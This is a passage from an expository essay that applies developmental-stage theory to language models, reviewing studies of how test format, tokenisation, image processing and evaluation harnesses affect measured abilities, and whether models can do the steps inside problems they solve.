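The easier test also had a problem. In 1986 Chris Moore and Douglas Frye had the teddy add or remove a counter, and children often still said that nothing had changed. Some of them had probably been watching the teddy instead of the counters. So a test can overstate ability as well as understate it, and a researcher who simplifies a test also needs a version in which the easy answer is wrong. Li and colleagues' reversed pictures were meant to provide one.

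### Are weaker models hurt more by awkward tests?

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of task demands from this research. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into a story adds a task demand, because the child must also understand the story.

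They tested 13 openly available models in four areas, each with a more demanding and a less demanding method. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model either had to write the price of the coat ($1.50) or only had to give that answer a higher probability than the tempting wrong one. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was correct or checked which sentence it gave a higher probability.

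Hu and Frank measured the difference between two methods in log odds for three of the areas:

demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is the share of right answers with the less demanding method and p₂ the share with the more demanding one. If a model gets 80% with one and 60% with the other, the gap is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. For predicting the last word of a passage, they compared the probabilities of the right word directly.

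The gap was generally larger for smaller models, and this pattern was statistically significant in every area except problems like the one about the coat. The less demanding methods also revealed one model's abilities earlier in its training.

Guessing could explain part of this. A model that can only guess gets half the answers right when it chooses between two options, but almost none when it writes its own. The gap would then shrink as models improved, even if neither test hid any ability. The results for grammar and word prediction don't have this problem, because guessing works equally well under both methods. They are therefore better evidence that a badly chosen test underestimates weak models more than strong ones.

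All 13 models had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Developers now routinely add instruction training, so a plainly worded question should be less of an obstacle for a current model. A picture or file in the question can still create an obstacle at an earlier stage.

### Four models and a grid of shapes

In *Species of Mind*, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 5.0, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek tests they had used for years to study how thinking develops. In one, a cartoon alien speaks Greek with mistakes in grammar, sound or meaning, which the child must find and correct. Children come close to a perfect score at about seven, and all four models got everything right.

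The main test has 85 questions, designed to cover reasoning from simple rules up to judging what counts as evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in some of the test's 14 areas, with scores for people aged about 15, 18 and 22.

| Area | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | DeepSeek | Age 15 | Age 18 | University students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing visual patterns | 83 | 83 | 67 | 33 | 52 | 72 | 90 |
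| Folding, rotation and perspective | 75 | 67 | 42 | 25 | 58 | 62 | 74 |
| Verbal analogies | 83 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Isolating variables | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 59 | 69 | 85 |
| Algebra | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 82 | 93 |
| Average of all 14 areas | 90.4 | 87.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 45.9 | 56.5 | 69.6 |

DeepSeek solved every algebra problem but only a quarter of the spatial ones, far fewer than the 15-year-olds did. ChatGPT and Gemini did better than both groups of teenagers in the two visual areas, and ChatGPT solved 75% of the spatial problems, one percentage point more than the university students. These two models therefore can reason spatially, though less well than they do in other areas. Demetriou and colleagues call the uneven results "savant-like".

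A separate test used four-by-four grids. Every row and column must contain one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross, and the child has to find the shape that belongs in a marked cell. If the marked row already has a square, a circle and a cross, the answer is the triangle. Some problems require combining a row with a column, and one doesn't give enough information to choose.

The researchers first uploaded the problems as a PDF, as they had done with the other tests. ChatGPT and Grok did badly, and Gemini and DeepSeek either called the problems impossible or gave irrelevant answers. The researchers then tried screenshots of the individual problems. DeepSeek did not accept these either, so they described each cell to it in words, such as "triangle" or "empty".

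| Problem | Format | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | DeepSeek | Age 5 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | PDF | 25 | None solved | 25 | None solved | 46 | 87 |
| One dimension | Screenshot or words | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | – | – |
| Two dimensions | PDF | 50 | None solved | 25 | None solved | 37 | 94 |
| Two dimensions | Screenshot or words | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 | – | – |
| Not enough information | PDF | 0 | None solved | 0 | None solved | 28 | 82 |
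| Not enough information | Screenshot or words | 100 | 100 (after feedback) | 100 (after feedback) | 100 (after feedback) | – | – |

ChatGPT did worse than a five-year-old on the simplest problems when they were presented in a PDF, but it made no mistakes with screenshots. Demetriou and colleagues attribute the improvement to formats that let the models analyse the patterns in their own way. A more mundane explanation fits ChatGPT and Gemini better. A screenshot is still a picture, but chat services often extract the text from a PDF and lose or shrink the images. The models may never have received the shapes properly, in which case the PDF test did not measure their reasoning.

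DeepSeek's recovery is different because a person had recognised the shapes for it. Its results show that it could apply the rule to a described grid, but not that it could see one. Grok also improved. It and DeepSeek took 4 to 20 minutes per problem, while ChatGPT and Gemini took seconds. The researchers infer that the slower two turned everything into words and the faster two worked with something like an image. Speed alone is weak evidence for that, since it also depends on the computers and on how much text a model writes before answering.

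There were only eight grid problems, so a rise from 25% to 100% on the simplest kind means three more right answers. Each problem had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Some models were also told when their answer was wrong and allowed to try again, which raises the chance of guessing correctly to 50% (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). The scoring also looks inconsistent, because scores of 25% and 50% on the two-dimensional problems fit a set of four, while 67% fits a set of three.

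Feedback also helped on the main test. Three models failed number series such as 9, 9, 12, 6, 18, 3, in which two series alternate. When they were told only that their choice was wrong, they looked for a second series and solved the problem. They had the competence to solve it but had stopped at the first pattern they tried. These later successes don't seem to count in the main results, even though Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek got full marks on the undecidable grid after similar feedback.

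The procedure was informal. The researchers chatted with each model, asked whether it would like to take part and presented the tests in a fixed order. The human scores came from earlier studies. The researchers also generated 300 artificial cases from the four models' results, but these can't show whether other models would behave the same way.

The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in November 2025. A favourable review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, praises the change of format but doesn't discuss the feedback or the number of problems. *Profiles of Mind* (2026), which appears to be a revised version, was also awaiting peer review when it appeared in July. Its abstract still reports weak visual-spatial results but no longer mentions the recovery. The study provides good evidence that format can ruin a result, but only weak evidence about how well any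 of these models reasons.

### What happens to letters and pictures on the way in

Before a language model processes a sentence, another program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers, which don't show the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text that "str" has one and "berry" has two. A person who had only heard the word would have similar trouble counting them.

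Some models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which became a popular joke in 2024. The mistake was weak evidence that they couldn't count. If a model first writes the word with a space between the letters, each letter usually becomes its own token, which gives the model separate letters to count.

Pictures go through more steps, and detail can disappear at several of them:

1. The system may shrink the picture to a standard size, which can erase thin lines and small gaps.
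2. It cuts the picture into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide.
3. A program called an image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. Developers have trained many encoders to match pictures with captions. The caption "apples on a table" fits five apples as well as six, so the encoder has little reason to preserve the difference.
4. Some systems merge neighbouring squares to save computing time, which blurs exact positions.
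5. The language model has to connect these numbers with words such as "left of" or "six".

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) found that leading models of the time often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed, though they did almost perfectly when the shapes were far apart. To locate the failure, the researchers trained a very simple program on the encoders' output, and it could answer the questions. The encoder had kept the detail, but the language model had failed to use it. So when a model "can't see", the detail may have been lost in the picture, the encoder or the language model, and each problem needs a different fix.

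Writing out the steps gets around another limit. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to give a total immediately, it must finish the whole count within that limit. If it writes "one, two, three" as it goes, it only has to read the last number and add one each time. People do much the same when they make tally marks.

A code tool goes further. A model asked to count the r's in "strawberry" can write a one-line program that counts them, so it only has to get the program right and report the result. In a picture task, the program might only enlarge a corner, leaving the model to recognise what is there, or it might follow a tangled line pixel by pixel and so do the spatial part of the task. The BabyVision scores of July 2026 don't show how much of each kind of help the models had.

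### Counting without being asked to

Tokens don't hide letters completely. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as a file in which every line stops before the eightieth character. To predict a break, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line, though it receives only tokens.

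The researchers traced the calculation inside the model. Some parts of the model add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Others compare this count with the width of the earlier lines to find how much room is left. The model then compares that room with the length of the likely next word. If 5 characters are left and the next word has 8, it predicts a line break.

The model represents each count as a point on a curve in a space of about six dimensions, not as a written number. Neighbouring counts are close together, and the curve distinguishes small counts more sharply than large ones, as people's rough sense of number does. When the researchers changed the internal count, the predicted line breaks changed, so the model was using the count to predict them.

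So a language model can learn a form of counting without being taught, because counting helps it predict text. This weakens the claim that such models have no basic number ability. But the ability is narrow. An internal count of characters doesn't help a model count apples in a photograph, and the study doesn't show that the model can use the count to answer a direct question about letters. Similarly, a cyclist may balance well without being able to say which way she steers when she starts to fall.

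### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, is a striking recent example of how a test's setup can affect results. Players have to explore each game, find out what it is about and then win it. The ARC Prize foundation designed the games to require only core knowledge and tried them out on about 500 members of the public before the launch.

A program called a harness passes each game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept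 the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly.

GPT-6 Astra's results, published in September on the day its release began, showed an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

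| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but its scores varied greatly between settings when it had only its notes. The harness doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning preserved. However, that score is from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a partly private set. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

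ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. The harness is reasonable for testing how well a model keeps notes, but the higher score is more informative about whether Astra can grasp the games. The human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking, so a model that has only a notepad faces a demand that they didn't.

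Neither score measures visual perception because, according to OpenAI, each frame of a game reaches the model as text, which gives it the position of everything. Astra's notes fit this format, and one records the player's position as "P=(24,20)", with the direction it is facing. The result shows that Astra can reason about objects and space once it has coordinates, but not that it could follow a ball under three cups in a video.

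In another setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no similar tools.

### Does an ability count if it needs a tool?

If a model can count objects only after someone lists them, or only by running a program, that is still enough for component dependence, which requires only the result of the lower step.

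One can also argue that such an ability is a real foundation. People count on their fingers, do long division on paper and wear glasses, and a bookkeeper who uses a calculator can still understand arithmetic. The blind children Hatwell studied did better when she put problems into words, and it would be odd to dismiss their reasoning because of that. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that language contains abstractions refined over many generations, and that a powerful enough learner can recover from it many of the ideas about things and causes on which human thought relies. If they are right, a model can acquire a usable understanding of objects from text, and a description of the scene just lets it apply what it has learned.

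In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world and predict the effects of one's actions. Mice and babies do this without language, and he thinks children learn language so quickly because they can already do it. A system that begins with language lacks this foundation, which he believes helps explain why its abilities are so uneven. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on AIME, a hard contest for American high-school students, in December 2025, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. OpenAI has released better models since. Contests for young children also tend to use many pictures, so part of the gap may come from vision.

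Tenenbaum's account explains unevenness after the fact but doesn't predict which failures will last. In March 2026 someone could have cited ARC-AGI-3 in its favour, because the best models scored below 1%. Six months later Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. Lupyan and colleagues have the opposite difficulty, because if a model fails to follow a ball under a cup, they can always say that it wasn't powerful enough or hadn't been trained on enough text.

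Hierarchical integration is a stricter standard than component dependence because it requires the lower ability to survive inside the higher one. A model that spells out a word and counts the letters itself meets this standard, because it uses its own ability within a larger task. A model that hands the counting to a program gets the result, but the program supplies the lower ability. When a researcher describes the grid, as happened with DeepSeek, the researcher supplies it. These cases can produce the same score, so anyone reporting that a model "can do it with help" should specify who or what supplied the help and whether the model sought it unprompted.

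Recoding also works only if the description keeps everything the task needs. Sixteen words can describe a grid of sixteen cells without any loss. Gemini's mistakes on BabyVision showed that a description of three tangled lines can lose necessary detail, because "it crosses the other line and continues to the right" can fit more than one route. A model that depends on descriptions therefore has the information it needs for grids, coordinates and typed quantities, but for tangled lines and hidden blocks it needs either better vision or a program that analyzes the image.

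## When a model solves a hard problem, can it do the steps inside it?

A model can argue about promises without following a tangled line, so we can learn little about its argument from its failure with the line. It would be much stranger if the model failed at a step in its own solution. Suppose it correctly answers that 3 × (4 + 1) is 15, but then answers that 4 + 1 is 6. Component dependence is the claim that nobody can do a task without being able to do the steps inside it. If that claim is true, the model should give these two answers only if one of the tests gave a misleading result or the model reached 15 without adding 4 and 1. To check for such failures, researchers can give a model a hard problem and then test it on each step separately.

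### How reliable does each step have to be?

If a solution has n steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole solution right with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |

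A model that gets 98% of steps right therefore solves about 67% of 20-step problems, and one that gets 95% right solves about 36%. To solve 90% of them, a model would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

A model can do better than this if it notices and fixes its mistakes. If it gets 95% of steps right and fixes four out of five of its errors, it ends up with 99% of steps right and solves 82% of the problems instead of 36%. It can also recall a solution from its training without doing the steps. But the success rate also rises when errors are concentrated in some of the problems. If a model gets every step right in half the problems and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it solves 56% of the problems without correcting or recalling anything.

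Models can also do worse than the product. To say where an opera's composer was born, you first have to know who composed it. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that on two-part questions like this, models answered both parts correctly but got the whole question wrong in up to 18% of cases. This is the reverse of Ben's pattern, and a stage theorist would expect it, because coordinating two actions takes more than being able to do each one.

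Slips can also produce Ben's pattern even when no ability is missing. If a model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves a 20-step problem and a researcher then tests it once on each step, there is a 33% chance that it will fail at least one.

### Hard questions with easy ones inside them

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test called ConsisEval in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. It has 732 pairs of questions about school mathematics, programming and following instructions. They took the easy questions from public tests and had GPT-4 write harder versions. Human annotators then chose and corrected these so that each easy question needed only some of the steps or knowledge required for the harder one. One easy question asks how many bedrooms John has if he owns two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows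 and asks how many windows there are.

They measured how often a model solves an easy question given that it has solved the hard one:

consistency score = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ),

where P(aᵢ) is the chance that the model solves the easy question in pair i, and P(bᵢ) is the chance that it solves the hard one. They estimated these chances by asking each question several times. The table shows some of the results for mathematics, in percent.

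| Model | Hard questions | Easy questions | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.8 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 86.9 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.2 | 70.5 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7 | 34.3 | 57.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average over the three areas, 92.2%. Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that it can still fail easy problems after solving harder ones, but slips alone could account for its score of 96.8% in mathematics. The formula treats the two answers as separate attempts, so a model that could do every easy question but slipped on a random 3.8% of them would score 96.2%.

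Llama 2 7B missed the easy question 42% of the time even on pairs whose hard question it could solve. This would make sense if the model did the easier steps unreliably and solved the hard question when it got them right.

Better evidence would be a pair on which a model is more likely to solve the hard question than the easy one. Yang and colleagues found some for GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 reached the right answer to the easy question but then kept going, using information in the question that only the hard one needed. In others, it used Thursday's dancing time instead of Tuesday's, took the cost of travel to mean the cost of tickets, started counting at day 1 instead of day 0, or made an error while solving an equation. In most of these cases, GPT-4 misread the question rather than lacked a step needed to solve it. A few pairs would also show this pattern by chance, because the estimates rest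 on a limited number of attempts.

The windows problem also shows how hard it is to guarantee that answering one question requires answering another. A model can multiply three bedrooms by two windows to get six windows per house, then double that for the two houses, which gives the right total without working out how many bedrooms the houses have altogether. Since the multiplications can be done in any sequence, the Model of Hierarchical Complexity would put both questions at the same order.

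Yang and colleagues did not test people. They say people should in theory score 100%, apart from careless mistakes, but the models' scores include careless mistakes too.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), compared easy and hard questions, but the easy ones weren't necessarily steps in the hard ones. Models did better on questions that people found easy, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty. These results are weaker evidence about components, because an easy sum that a model misses may play no part in the harder one it solved. The researchers later collected failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the collection doesn't show how often such failures happen.

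Newer models show the same general pattern. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests planning in Bangla with tasks such as booking appointments. As expected, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did better on the easy plans (96% right) than on the hard ones (69%), but it still got some easy plans wrong.

### Defining a word without being able to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

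After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% wrong when deciding whether something was an example of the concept. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55, but it is scaled so that 1 equals guessing, which would get half the questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that works through problems in writing first, was the best at recognising examples but tied for the worst at editing them.

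In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. So it could state the rule and judge the rhyme, but it didn't use both abilities together when filling the gap.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because anyone who can clearly define a concept understands it. They say a model that can define a concept but can't use it has "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues overstate the contrast with people. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply, and Delazer and Benke's patient could produce multiplication facts without understanding arithmetic.

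Some of the errors may also be disagreements about the right answer. For psychological biases, the researchers asked behavioural scientists to label 40 posts from an online forum. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias, but it is much clearer whether two words rhyme.

The results don't contradict component dependence, because using a concept is not a step in defining it. A model can produce a good definition of a sonnet by drawing on the many definitions in its training text. The study is therefore better evidence that recall can look like understanding than that models do hard tasks without being able to do the steps inside them.

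All seven models date from early 2025 or before. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related test of newer models, using groups of questions that put the same problem in different logical forms. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right. But GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers in only 86.6% of the groups, and GPT-5.4-mini in 60.3%, or 85.4% when it reasoned in writing. Some logical forms were probably harder for the smaller model, because if it made errors equally often on every version, a group would need about 46 questions to bring its consistency down to 60%. Changing a sentence to the passive voice caused most models little trouble. When GPT-5.4 reasoned in writing, its consistency was 97.7% without the questions about "all" and "some". The Model of Hierarchical Complexity puts reasoning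 about "all" and "some" at order 9, below solving equations.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that models "collapse" when a puzzle gets long enough. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The Apple researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a program.

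Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. For the models tested, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and eventually fell to about zero. When the instructions included the method, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

A small, constant error rate per move can produce a collapse like this, even if the model hasn't reached a limit on its reasoning. A model that gets 99.7% of moves right would solve 91% of five-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles.

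However, the models' first mistakes came too early for a constant error rate to explain the results. With eight disks, they typically went wrong around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles. So the moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, although the rules stayed the same. Randomness in choosing words was not the main cause either. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at a setting that always picks the most probable next word, it never solved the eight-disk puzzle, compared with 18% of attempts under the usual random choice.

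Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three main objections, in a reply for which Claude Opus did most of the writing:

- The answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of space at 12 or 13 disks, and some models announced that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- Some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this can't be done, but the models still got a zero.
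- Several models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

The length objection doesn't explain the early failures. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, but that wouldn't explain an illegal move at move 40.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

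The programs show that the models knew the method, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Writing the program doesn't involve making any of the moves, so a model that can write it but can't carry out 255 moves is not an exception to component dependence.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so answer length could hardly matter, but the model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. It did very well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even moving 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, because few sequences of moves are safe. Unsolvable puzzles therefore seem to explain much of the River Crossing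 result, but answer length doesn't explain the Hanoi result.

The collapse also appears in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again reports a sharp collapse as solutions get longer.

### One move at a time

The Hanoi results mostly show models that can make single moves but can't finish the puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a case that looks more like Ben's. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap ends on a line with one empty cell. The checkers may only move forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With 15 checkers of each colour, the solution takes 255 moves. The instructions included the best strategy, and the models couldn't use tools.

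The researchers first showed the model a board and asked for only the next move and the resulting board. Most steps almost never went wrong, but a few went wrong half the time or more. They also asked for eight steps in a row, starting from different positions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right from each starting position.

| Starting position | Hardest step right |
|---|---|
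| At the hardest step | 50% |
| One step earlier | 74% |
| Two steps earlier | 100% |

GPT-5.2 could therefore complete a series of moves that included the hardest step, but failed that step half the time when it came first. If a researcher had tested only the whole series and the single step, the model would have seemed able to complete the series without being able to do one of its steps.

The mistakes suggest a simpler explanation, that the models were miscounting identical letters. With 13 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 often wrote one B too many in a long row of blue checkers on its hardest steps, while o4-mini left out an R from a row of red ones. A model that starts two steps earlier has already written a correct board or two and may be able to copy most of the next one. If so, the way the researchers presented the single step hid an ability that the model showed in the longer series.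 Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering each checker, like the Hanoi disks, but they didn't test this. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single step was at most 8%.

Voting couldn't remove the errors because they were too consistent. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 answers will be right only about 2% of the time. Even with voting, o4-mini never finished the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour when it worked one step at a time. It finished 76% of the time when the researchers combined votes from overlapping eight-step series.

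### A slip, a memory or another method

Even if both tests are fair, a model can get a whole problem right and one of its steps wrong for several reasons. One of Noelting's hardest juice problems shows how to tell these reasons apart. Suppose a model correctly says that five glasses of juice to eight of water tastes more strongly of orange than three to five, but then says that 3 × 13 is 36. Noelting's oldest pupils needed that product, 39, to compare the mixtures as 40/104 and 39/104 juice.

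The model may have slipped on the multiplication by chance, or it may have guessed the juice answer, which would be right one time in three. It may also have recalled the answer from a text about Noelting's test. Or it may have used a different method, such as turning the mixtures into decimals (0.375 and 0.385), which doesn't involve 3 × 13.

| What the researcher does | If the multiplication was a slip | If the model recalled the answer | If it used another method |
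|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for 3 × 13 many times | Nearly always right | May keep failing | May keep failing |
| Gives new mixtures of similar difficulty | Usually solves them | Does much worse | Usually solves them |
| Supplies a wrong value for 3 × 13 during the work | Conclusion may change | Conclusion stays the same | Conclusion stays the same |

Repeating the question is the easiest check. If a model slips 2% of the time, the chance that it gets the same step wrong in at least three of five attempts is less than one in 10,000. Repeating the juice problem with the mixtures in a different order would also help show whether the model's first answer was a guess.

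*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows that a model can act consistently and still be wrong. In 61 cases, a model took the same actions every time it attempted a hard task, and in 52 of those it failed every time. That share is high partly because the researchers called a task hard only if the average success rate was below 40%. In another 69 cases the model's actions varied, and in 27 of those it succeeded at least once. Someone who saw only one failed attempt from those 27 cases could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

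New mixtures are a good test of recall only if they are no harder than the old ones. A researcher could use (7,11) and (9,14), but these fractions are closer together and the products are larger, so a model that calculates might also do worse. Changing "juice" to "paint" and keeping the numbers would avoid this problem, but a model could still recall that 5/13 is more than 3/8, so it is better to try both changes.

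Supplying a wrong value for 3 × 13 shows whether the model uses that product, but a careful model may correct the mistake. The model's written work can reveal another method, though the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can test this more directly by altering its value for 3 × 13, as Anthropic's researchers altered the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they would first have to find where the model represents that value, and outsiders usually can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models.

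## Does such a system occupy a higher stage?

Suppose a town council asks a multimodal model whether to close every other stop on a circular bus route. The model gives a good argument. With fewer stops, each bus completes the loop faster, so the town's two buses come more often and passengers spend less time waiting and riding. But the remaining stops are further apart, so passengers walk further at both ends of the trip. The council should therefore close stops on a route with many and keep them all on a route with few. The council shows the model a map and asks how many stops this route has. The model's answer is 12, but the route has 10.

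Whether the model has reached a higher stage depends partly on who counts the stops. In version A, the council tells the model that there are 10, but in version B the model gets only the map and has to count them itself.

### Ten stops or twelve

We can quantify the argument with a few assumptions. A bus takes 20 minutes to drive the 8-kilometre loop, plus a minute at each stop. The average passenger rides halfway round and walks at 80 metres a minute. On average, people wait half the time between buses, and the distance to the nearest stop is a quarter of the gap between stops.

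With 10 stops, the loop takes 30 minutes and a bus comes every 15. Closing five stops cuts the loop to 25 minutes and the gap between buses to 12.5. The average wait falls from 7.5 minutes to 6.25, and the average ride from 15 minutes to 12.5. But the stops are now 1,600 metres apart instead of 800, which adds 200 metres of walking at each end, or 5 minutes altogether.

| Effect of closing half the stops | If there are 10 stops | If there are 12 stops |
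|---|---|---|
| Less waiting | 1.25 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Less riding | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| More walking | 5 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Average trip | 1.25 minutes longer | 0.3 minutes shorter |

In version A, the model correctly advises the council to keep the stops. In version B, it counts 12 and advises closing half of them. If it had counted 8, an equally large error, its advice would have been right, and someone who checked only the advice would not have noticed the miscount.

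In the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, each link in the argument, such as "fewer stops, shorter wait", is of order 10. The whole argument is plausibly of order 11, because it weighs links that pull in opposite directions and shows that the number of stops determines which one outweighs the other. A list of causes wouldn't reach order 11. In their scoring manual, Commons and colleagues discuss an adult in therapy who listed what a couple should do to build intimacy. They scored the answer at stage 10, partway towards 11, because the conditions were only added together. Counting is at order 6 or 7, since Commons mentions it at both.

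The stage formula takes the highest order completed, so the model is at stage 11 for arguments of this kind in version A, but it gets no credit at order 11 in version B. Commons holds that a person either completes a task correctly or doesn't complete it, so sound reasoning about waits and walks does not make up for the wrong advice. But one success is enough under his 2007 wording, so a model that counts the stops correctly 30% of the time has an 83% chance of getting credit within five attempts.

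Piaget's integration requirement casts doubt on whether the model occupies a higher stage in either version. In version A, the council supplied the count, so the model's success doesn't show that it did any counting as part of its argument. In version B, the argument depends on the model's own counting, which fails. But the model might count stops correctly from a typed list and only have trouble finding them on a map. It would then have the lower-stage ability despite failing the map task.

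| Criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage formula | Stage 11 for this kind of task | No credit at order 11 |
| Component dependence | The council supplies the step | The step fails and spoils the advice |
| Acquisition dependence | No verdict, since the result doesn't show how the model learned | No verdict |
| Cross-domain dependence | The success counts against it | No verdict, since counting is part of the task |
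| Hierarchical integration | In doubt, because the count is borrowed | In doubt, because the count is wrong |
| Structure of the whole | Absent, because the abilities don't appear together | Absent |

### Yes, for that task

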